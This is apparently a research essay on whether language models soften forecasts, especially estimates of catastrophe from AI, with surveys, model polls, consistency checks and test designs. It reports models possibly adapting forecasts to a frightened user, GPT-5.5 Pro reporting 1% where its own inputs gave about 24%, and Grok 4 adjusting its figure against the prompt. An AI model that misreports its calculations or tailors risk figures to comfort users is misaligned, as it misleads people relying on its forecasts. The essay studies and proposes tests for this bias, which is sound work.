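The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its participants might give different answers today. Newer human figures are mostly higher, but many of them measure something else. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe in that study could mean a financial loss of $100 billion or a million deaths, whereas a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people.

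Other figures come from people who are unusually worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the median member of a self-selected audience at Harvard put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 40% to 60%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports an estimate of 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who also said that giving such numbers is "just making a wild guess". According to Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano warned in September 2026 of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, which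 needn't mean extinction.

Researchers who are worried about AI may also be more likely to answer surveys about it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because its questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* reports that existential risk was not prominent when a University College London team asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most, without suggesting any answers. Human opinion is so divided that almost any answer from a model would look too low to some people and too high to others.

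### Repeating published estimates

Models may be repeating what people have written. In Kauk's study, 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and such sources may have influenced other explanations that didn't mention them. Copying could also explain why the models' answers differ so much less than the researchers' do, since models trained on the same articles would learn roughly the same average.

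But a model that copied the 2023 survey accurately would answer 5%, and the typical answer was 10%. Other well-known estimates are closer to 10%. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2120, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. Models also misreport the survey. In a poll by the AI software vendor Opper, Grok 4 gave the 2023 survey's median as 10% and then gave 10% as its own estimate.

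If the models copied most of their answers from published figures, 10% is weak evidence about the effect of assistant training. The models would also inherit any errors in those figures, whether too comforting or too alarming.

### How much the wording matters

Opper's 2026 polls are informal, with one published answer per model, but they show how easily the figure changes. In the poll that included Grok 4's answer, Opper asked 50 models for their actual reasoning and a central estimate of the probability of "catastrophic/existential/suffering risks" from advanced AI, a broader question than Kauk's. Opper summarised the answers as 10% to 20%.

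In another poll on the same outcomes, Opper told the models to build a mathematical model from first principles and not to use anyone else's estimate. The median rose to 21%, and answers ranged from about 1% for GPT-5.5 Pro to 64% for DeepSeek V3.2, which had given 10% to 20% under the other wording. This fits the idea that published estimates normally keep the models' answers close to one another. However, most models multiplied three or four guesses, such as the chance that advanced AI arrives and the chance that it has harmful goals, and small differences in each guess make a large difference to the product.

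The calculations don't always support the answers either. GPT-5.5 Pro assumed a starting risk of 0.001% a year that grows by 30% a year, compounded continuously, for 30 years. Those inputs give a total risk of about 24%, but it reported 1%. Its answer described the result as "deliberately modest to reflect uncertainty", which sounds like softening, though the model may just have miscalculated. Grok 4 raised its estimate from a calculated 7.8% to a reported 12%, even though the prompt forbade such adjustments.

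Models' forecasts also depend on which outcome the question names. Opper's *What is your p(doom)* asked five models for the chance that superintelligent AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 chose 26–50%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast chose 1–10%. Opper's *Chance AI ends humanity* asked six models about literal extinction, and Claude Opus 4.6 chose 10%. Its two answers are consistent if it assigns disempowerment a much higher probability than extinction. GLM 5's answers are harder to reconcile. It gave extinction a 25% chance, but in the first-principles poll it gave any existential or catastrophic outcome only a 4% chance over the next 50 years. Both can be right only if most of the extinction risk comes after about 2075.

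The extinction question was part of a debate in which the models read one another's arguments. Kimi K2.5 moved from 25% to 10%, which four other models had already chosen. Its stated reasons were Claude's argument that some people would survive almost any disaster and expert surveys with medians of 5–10%. The argument is reasonable, but the surveys are weaker support because the 2023 question that Kauk reused covers disempowerment as well as extinction. Kimi saw the votes along with the arguments, so we can't tell whether it was persuaded or just joined the majority. GLM 5 read the same arguments and stayed at 25%. The answer options also limited the result, since there were none between 3% and 10%.

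A model may also adapt its forecast to the person asking, an effect Botas and colleagues measured on other subjects. Kauk's prompt gave no hint of the user's opinion or mood, so the results don't rule out that a frightened user would get a lower figure.

### Differences between developers and the missing base models

If training softened or heightened these answers, models from developers with different training methods should give different figures. Kauk found only a small difference by region. Models from Chinese developers gave odds about 1.25 times those of American models, which would raise a probability of 10% to about 12%, and a joint test of all regions found no statistically significant difference.

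The larger split that appears in Opper's five-model poll does not persist under other wordings. In that poll, the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot gave higher estimates than those from Google and xAI. In the debate about extinction, the models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all chose 10%. In the first-principles poll, Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave 56% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro gave 1%, reversing the two companies' order in the five-model poll.

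Developers could have reasons to make their models either downplay or emphasize the risk of AI catastrophe. They want customers to trust their products, but some of their leaders warn publicly about the danger. No one seems to have published a comparison of base models and their assistant versions on this question, and Kauk tested only chat, instruction-following and reasoning models.

Such a comparison would be cheap. Kauk's 3,330 queries cost about $35 in total, and 119 of the 241 models have openly available weights, some with base versions too. But a base model continues whatever kind of document the prompt resembles, so it might give 5% when completing a survey of AI researchers and 50% when completing a post on a forum for worried people. To attribute a difference to training, researchers would need to have the base and trained versions complete the same documents, of several kinds.

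### Do these probabilities mean anything?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a sound basis for estimating this risk. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from thousands of earlier crashes, but there are no past cases of AI destroying a civilisation. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid strike because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts varies with asteroid size. There is no comparable theory of advanced AI, so forecasters must rely on personal judgement, which varies enormously. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

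Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions can't show whether a forecaster overestimates rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, this habit worsens the Brier score by an average of only 0.0000003. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better score.

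The number is so large because the two forecasters answer different questions and nearly all the questions are about events that aren't rare, so luck obscures the difference between the forecasters. If both answered the same questions, and every event had a true probability below 1%, about a thousand questions would usually be enough. Lee and colleagues found overestimates of this kind with 940 rare events in a simulated city. Researchers can therefore test whether a model exaggerates small risks. The other objection remains, because skill at forecasting simulated disasters may not carry over to forecasts about AI.

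Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. The logarithmic score also gives forecasters a reason to round small risks up, because the penalty is infinite if they assign an event zero probability and it happens. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, models that repeat those estimates exaggerate the danger.

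The usual reply is that decisions need some estimate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calls finding the right probability "daunting" and declines to make a prediction, but it still asks how much society should pay to remove the risk, which depends on how large the risk is. If a safety measure would halve the danger at a cost equal to 1% of everything the catastrophe would destroy, it is worth adopting when the risk is above 2%. A government that rejects the measure is acting as if the risk were below 2%, even if it never names a probability. On these assumptions, the measure is justified by the typical model's estimate of 10% but not by the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction.

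*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways humanity could survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, governments ban the research, powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is about 6%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 41%. This structure shows where an estimate comes from and makes disagreements easier to locate, but forecasters still have to estimate the four probabilities.

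The reply doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor. They accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, but object to governments using them to impose burdens on people who reasonably reject them. A model's forecast can't resolve that objection, especially when a change in wording can move it from 10–20% to 64%.

### What short-term questions can add

Some forecasts about AI can already be checked. EA Crux Project's *Expert Opinion* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while AI experts gave it 8.6%. It did so in July 2025. This is some evidence that both groups expected AI to progress too slowly, superforecasters more so, though one event can't establish which group is better calibrated.

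Different expectations about the speed of AI progress would explain only part of the disagreement between superforecasters and experts about extinction. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times as high. Much of the dispute is therefore about what such AI would do, which a mathematics contest can't test.

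Short-term questions could also test whether models soften forecasts about AI in particular. Researchers could ask about unwelcome events, such as a developer reporting that its model had acted without permission on a live website, and about welcome ones, such as a new AI-designed drug passing a trial. If models underestimated the probability of only the unwelcome events, that would be a reason to suspect that 10% is too low as well. Accurate forecasts of both would be weaker evidence that 10% is about right, because none of the events would resemble the end of human control.

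## How to check whether a forecast is calibrated or comforting

Someone who gets one forecast from a chatbot can check whether it is consistent with the chatbot's other answers and whether it changes with the user's apparent mood. These checks can expose a bad forecast, but they can't prove that a forecast is calibrated, because calibration can only be measured across many forecasts. Testing for softening takes hundreds of questions with known outcomes, or thousands for the rarest disasters.

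### Checks on a single forecast

Suppose a chatbot gives a 12% chance that two countries will go to war next year. The easiest check is to ask, in a new conversation, for the chance that they won't. If the answer is 80%, the two add up to only 92%. The second answer implies a 20% chance of war, and averaging that with the first gives 16%. Averaging cancels any tendency to answer both questions too high or too low by the same amount. It doesn't cancel softening, which would lower the chance of war and raise the chance of peace. A model that softened its answers to 12% and 88% would pass the check and get a perfect Skew on OptimismBench.

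Averaging percentages works badly for small risks. If a model gives 1% for war and 89% for peace, the second answer implies an 11% chance of war, and the simple average is 6%. Paleka and colleagues' study of consistency measures such a mismatch by the profit a trader could make from it. Their method for removing it amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds, which gives 3.4% here. For the 12% and 20%, the same method gives 15.6%, so the simple average of 16% is good enough.

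A mismatch may also be noise. Paleka and colleagues count two answers as inconsistent if the trader would profit at least as much from them as from forecasts of 50% and 60% for opposite events. The 12% and 80% only just count as inconsistent. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, was inconsistent on 58% of pairs of opposite questions taken from forecasting sites. But it was also inconsistent on 56% of pairs that asked the same question in different words, so much of its inconsistency probably didn't come from the word "not". Asking each version several times and averaging the answers reduces this noise.

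A less obvious check is to ask a model for the chance of war, the chance that a war, if it began, would draw in a third country, and the chance that both happen. The first two multiplied together should equal the third. Of the ten consistency rules that Paleka and colleagues tested, this one was among the best guides to accuracy. The correlation between violating it and having a worse Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the rule that compares a question with its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the less consistent models were, if anything, more accurate. They tested only a small set of forecasters, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

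Multiplying a model's probabilities can sometimes reveal that it softens its forecasts, even if it passes the check on opposites. Suppose the true chance of war is 20% and half of such wars would spread, so the chance of a war that spreads is 10%. A model that halves the odds of every bad outcome would put the chance of war at 11%, the chance that a war would spread at 33%, and the chance of both at 5.3%. The first two should multiply to the third, but they multiply to only 3.7%. However, hedging also makes the product too low, and ordinary noise could easily hide a gap this small.

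Consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question satisfies the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to fit this rule, the forecasts became more consistent but not reliably more accurate.

Another check is to ask the same question as a frightened person and as a neutral analyst. If the frightened version consistently gets a lower probability, the model is adjusting its forecast to the user. The difference doesn't show which forecast is more accurate, and the check won't detect a model that softens its forecasts equally for everyone.

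The two versions should differ in mood but not in facts. Cho and Koshiyama found that adding one favourable sentence to a scenario raised two models' estimates by 13 to 15 points, and adding one unfavourable sentence lowered them by 7 to 10. In one pair, the favourable sentence described a company founder with ten years in the industry, and the unfavourable one described a founder with no start-up experience. A forecaster should respond to facts like these. Similarly, someone who writes "I'm terrified, and the embassy has just closed" is expressing fear but also giving the chatbot evidence, the embassy's closure.

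In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models 100 questions with a plain prompt and 37 variations on it. Emotional language made little difference to the average forecast, which was 45.3% with the plain prompt, 46.1% with an emotional appeal and 45.1% with a prompt that raised the personal stakes. But these prompts were meant to motivate the models to forecast well, which is different from showing them a frightened user. The questions also covered many subjects, so lower forecasts of bad events and higher forecasts of good ones could have cancelled out in the average.

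The user can also ask the model how often similar events have happened, and check the figure. A forecast well below the historical rate needs a good reason. Simple averages can be more accurate than models. Lee and colleagues found that, in the strategy game FreeCiv, forecasting the average frequency from other games beat all 24 models on questions with a true probability between 5% and 95%. In their city simulator, however, 17 of the 24 models beat the equivalent average.

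A historical rate depends on which past cases count as similar, and an old rate can be falsely comforting when circumstances have changed. Asking a model for the rate may not improve its forecast much. In the prompt tests by Schoenegger and colleagues, telling models to start from the historical frequency improved the Brier score by 0.011, which could easily be due to chance. Telling them to use Bayesian reasoning, which means updating a starting probability as evidence comes in, made the score worse by 0.030.

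Finally, the user can ask the chatbot to name the mildest event that would count and estimate its probability, since FutureSearch's agent sometimes considered only the most extreme version. If the chatbot gives 12% for a war and 10% for any deadly clash, at least one answer is wrong, because every war would include a deadly clash. o1-mini's forecasts broke rules of this kind in 27% of cases from forecasting sites and 18% of those from the news. This check can reveal a possibility the model left out, but it can't detect a model that gives every version too low a probability.

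A forecast can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. If the true chance of war is 12%, a chatbot could tell everyone 6%, put the chance of peace at 94% and rate small clashes as somewhat more likely than war. Only a comparison with the historical rate might raise suspicion.

### Designing a test for softening

A proper test starts by recording the model's forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. The events should be ones that nearly everyone would call good or bad, and someone who hasn't seen the forecasts should label them. In each category, half the events should break the status quo and half should continue it. All the events should be about equally likely.

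Among events with a probability of about 10%, a bad change might be war breaking out between two neighbours at peace, and a good change might be a long war ending this month. A bad continuation might be a war that goes on although both sides are about to sign a ceasefire. A good continuation might be a truce that holds although most observers expect it to collapse.

The table shows the signed error, in percentage points, that each bias would cause if every event had a true probability of 10%. As in the earlier table of the four errors, hedging moves every forecast halfway to 50%, and the other biases halve or double the odds.

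| Bias | Bad change | Good change | Bad continuation | Good continuation | Bad minus good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softening | −4.7 | +8.2 | −4.7 | +8.2 | −12.9 |
| No-change bias | −4.7 | −4.7 | +8.2 | +8.2 | 0 |
| Yes-bias | +8.2 | +8.2 | +8.2 | +8.2 | 0 |
| Hedging | +20 | +20 | +20 | +20 | 0 |

Of the four biases, only softening makes the average error on bad events differ from the average error on good ones. The other three affect both kinds of event equally, so they cancel when the two averages are compared.

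That cancellation depends on matching the probabilities. In Lee and colleagues' FreeCiv tests, forecasts of events with a true probability of 5% or less averaged 21%, against a true figure of 2%. The same models' forecasts on questions between 5% and 95% averaged 31%, against a true figure of 50%. The signed errors were therefore about +19 and −19 points. The models would have looked very alarmist if the rare events had been disasters and the likelier ones good outcomes, and would have seemed to soften their forecasts heavily if the labels had been reversed.

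Outside a simulation, nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers would have to match events by estimated probability, using historical rates or crowd forecasts made before the outcome. The match can be rough for individual questions, as long as it isn't systematically worse for bad events than for good ones.

To find out whether assistant training causes softening, researchers should run the test on the base and assistant versions of the same model. Both can complete the same plain document, such as a list of forecasting questions and their answers, followed by a new question. The assistant should also answer in its usual chat format, because training may change its behaviour mainly in that format.

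Researchers need to report what share of the base model's replies they could read. On OptimismBench, that share was only about 60% for two Llama base models and 11% for the Mistral base model. It was at least 99% for Gemma-2-2b, so unreadable replies can't explain that model's 53.5-point rise in Skew, although a tendency to repeat certain numbers still could.

### How many questions the test needs

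Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will have a signed error that isn't exactly zero, because of luck. For n independent questions with a true probability p, the typical size of that luck, called the standard error, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Researchers usually take an error seriously when it is about two standard errors from zero. At a true probability of 10%, 144 questions give a standard error of 2.5 points, so a 5-point shift just reaches that threshold. But if the true shift is 5 points, the measured shift will fall below the threshold about half the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for planning a test that is more likely to detect the shift. The last column of the table adapts this formula to signed errors.

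| True probability | Average forecast | Questions for even odds of detection | Questions for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 400 | about 780 |
| 10% | 5% | 144 | about 280 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 1,600 | about 3,100 |

Comparing bad events with good ones adds a second source of random error. For forecasts of 10%, it takes 288 questions in each group to have a 50% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the groups. If the model also overstates the probability of good outcomes, as in the softening row of the earlier table, the difference grows to about 13 points, and 44 questions in each group give the same chance of detecting it.

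These figures assume that the questions are independent, but wars and outbreaks come in clusters. If 144 questions cover only 12 crises, and everything in a crisis tends to go wrong together, the test may contain little more information than 12 questions, which would make the standard error nearly 9 points instead of 2.5. Miller found that accounting for related questions roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test. Offsetting an increase that large would take nine times as many questions, or about 1,300 instead of 144. It's better to add questions about new crises in different regions and years than more questions about the same one.

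Comparing base and assistant models needs much less data. Both models forecast the same events, so subtracting one signed error from the other cancels the outcomes and leaves only the difference between the forecasts. Miller recommends comparing models question by question for a similar reason. If the effect of training varies across questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 63 bad events and 63 good ones would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the effects on the two groups. This would show whether training pushes forecasts in a comforting direction. Researchers would still need outcomes to learn whether training made the forecasts less accurate, since the base model's forecasts might have been too pessimistic.

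Simulated worlds avoid much of the problem of luck, because researchers can replay them to estimate the true probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did. A test for softening could also describe the same simulated numbers as infections in one prompt and as vaccinations in another, so that the true probabilities match exactly. Such a test could still miss softening, because a model might soften forecasts about a real war but not about an imaginary city.

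### Scoring rare events

The Brier score barely penalizes errors on small risks. If a disaster has a 1% chance and a model forecasts 0.1%, the error adds (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008, to the expected penalty. Forecasting 45% when the true chance is 50% adds 0.0025, about 30 times as much, although understating a disaster's probability tenfold is arguably the worse mistake.

The logarithmic score is more sensitive to such errors. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty for stating q instead is

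p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

By this measure, the penalty for saying 0.1% when the risk is 1% is 0.014, nearly three times the 0.005 penalty for saying 45% when the risk is 50%. Lee and colleagues used the same formula, in different units, to score rare events.

The Brier score's weakness on rare events can decide which forecaster looks best when scores are averaged over many subjects. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores 0.125. Another forecaster, who knows only the historical rate of the rare events but does somewhat better than chance on the coin flips, gets a better (lower) score of about 0.1. The paper recommends reporting the Brier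 score, calibration and the logarithmic score together.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In an election for pope with 100 candidates, giving each one a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who is more likely to win. Someone who gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, is more useful but looks worse calibrated on that one election.

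The logarithmic score still requires large samples. If 100 independent disasters each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none happens. A forecaster who said 0.1% every time would then score better than one who correctly said 1%.

The test is also sensitive to mistakes in the record of what happened. In their earlier consistency study, Paleka and colleagues used an AI search tool to settle questions and found error rates of up to 5%. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 0.1%, but the records are wrong 1% of the time in either direction. About 1.1% of the possible disasters will appear to have happened, and an accurate forecaster will seem to have understated the risk by a factor of eleven. When testing forecasts of very rare events, someone therefore needs to check every recorded disaster by hand.

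### Judging only the disasters that happened

After a war or a financial crash, people judge forecasters by whether they predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this rewards those who always predict calamity. The paper describes a simulation comparing a forecaster who made the best use of the available information with one who added 2.5 units to each of those forecasts. Over all outcomes, the first forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the second's was 2.51. On the highest 5% of outcomes, their average errors were 1.35 and 1.16, so the forecaster who always exaggerated looked better.

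After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting forecasts by outcome biases the evaluation. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives half of all possible wars a 10% chance and the other half 50%. Its forecasts average 43% for the wars that happen, which looks far too low, and 24% for those that don't, which looks too high. Anyone who looked only at the wars that happened would wrongly conclude that the model softens its forecasts.

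Lerch and colleagues suggest grouping events by forecast rather than by outcome. Researchers can collect every event to which the model gave about a 10% chance and count how many happened. This requires a record of all the crises that passed without disaster, which is hard to compile from news archives.

### Leaked outcomes

Waiting for outcomes takes months or years, so researchers often run a backtest, in which a model forecasts past events as if they were still to come. A backtest can mislead if the model's training text includes those events. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads a US central bank statement from 2021. If its training text included news from 2022, the model could predict that inflation was about to rise without inferring it from the statement.

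Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe partial memory as a pull towards the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

The outcome is 1 or 0, and w is the strength of the model's memory of it, from 0 to 1. Memory multiplies the forecast's error by 1 − w, so it multiplies the Brier score by (1 − w)². Half-strength memory (w = 0.5) therefore cuts the Brier score by 75%, while full memory (w = 1) cuts it to zero.

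In this model, leakage is greatest for events that surprised the crowd and that the training text covered well, such as unexpected wars and pandemics. For these events, leakage can hide softening almost completely. Suppose the true chance of each war is 10% and a softening model forecasts 5%. The training text includes news of the wars that happened, and this leakage moves the model's forecasts for those wars halfway to 100%, from 5% to 52.5%. There is no such news about the wars that never started, so those forecasts stay at 5%. The average forecast is then 9.75%, and the signed error is only a quarter of a percentage point.

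The usual way to check whether a model has memorised the answers is to compare its scores on questions settled before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training text is supposed to end. Zhang and Stadie show that this doesn't work. They scored five leading models on questions settled at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, probably because a model legitimately knows more about events close to its cutoff. The usual check would count that difference as leakage.

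Zhang and Stadie propose two better comparisons. The first is to look for a sudden drop in accuracy at the model's cutoff. This suggests leakage, because memorised outcomes stop there while legitimate knowledge should fade gradually afterwards. The second is to compare the model with a similar one whose cutoff came before all the test events. Using these methods, they found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff, and no significant leakage in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check. Backtests can therefore be useful, but only with a comparison of this kind.

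*Reading or Remembering?* describes another probe, in which the tester gives the model only a date and asks what happened. A model that hasn't seen the outcome may still guess better than chance, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model remembered it.

In their paper on pitfalls, Paleka and colleagues list ways a backtest can leak answers even when the model doesn't remember them. One is to include questions that reveal their own answers. Suppose a backtest run before 2036 asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. If the researchers already know the outcome, the answer must be yes, because "no" couldn't be certain until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known data set had been settled early in this way. A model that noticed the pattern would give high probabilities to disasters for reasons unrelated to its view of the world.

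Search engines also leak information about later events, even when results are restricted by date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Questions written from old news articles are biased in a different way, because journalists mostly report what happened and rarely write about outbreaks that didn't occur.

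Comparing the base and assistant versions of a model removes some of this leakage, because both were first trained on the same text. But Paleka and colleagues warn that a published cutoff may cover only that text, and the human ratings used to train the assistant can come from later. The assistant might then give a disaster a higher probability than the base model does because its later training data included the outcome. Testing only on events after the assistant's release avoids this.

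### Comparing a model with a crowd

A crowd's forecast is available immediately, but it can be wrong. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* compared leading models with betting markets on 1,367 events. The best commercial models had Brier scores similar to the market's, and all the selected models were better calibrated than the market, so a model's forecast isn't necessarily too low just because it is below the market's. The two forecasts may also be for different questions. For example, the market's 13% before the Iran war covered a much shorter period than the models' forecasts.

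A model's agreement with a crowd is also weak evidence, because the model may have copied the crowd's forecast. Paleka and colleagues note that people had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, so any model trained or searching after betting began could have found the odds.

One proposal is to give the model the crowd's forecast openly and measure whether it can improve on it. Researchers could use the same set-up to test for softening by showing the model the market's price for matched good and bad events and recording which way it moves. If it usually goes below the price on bad events and above it on good ones, and the market's prices prove more accurate, softening would explain the pattern but copying the price would not.
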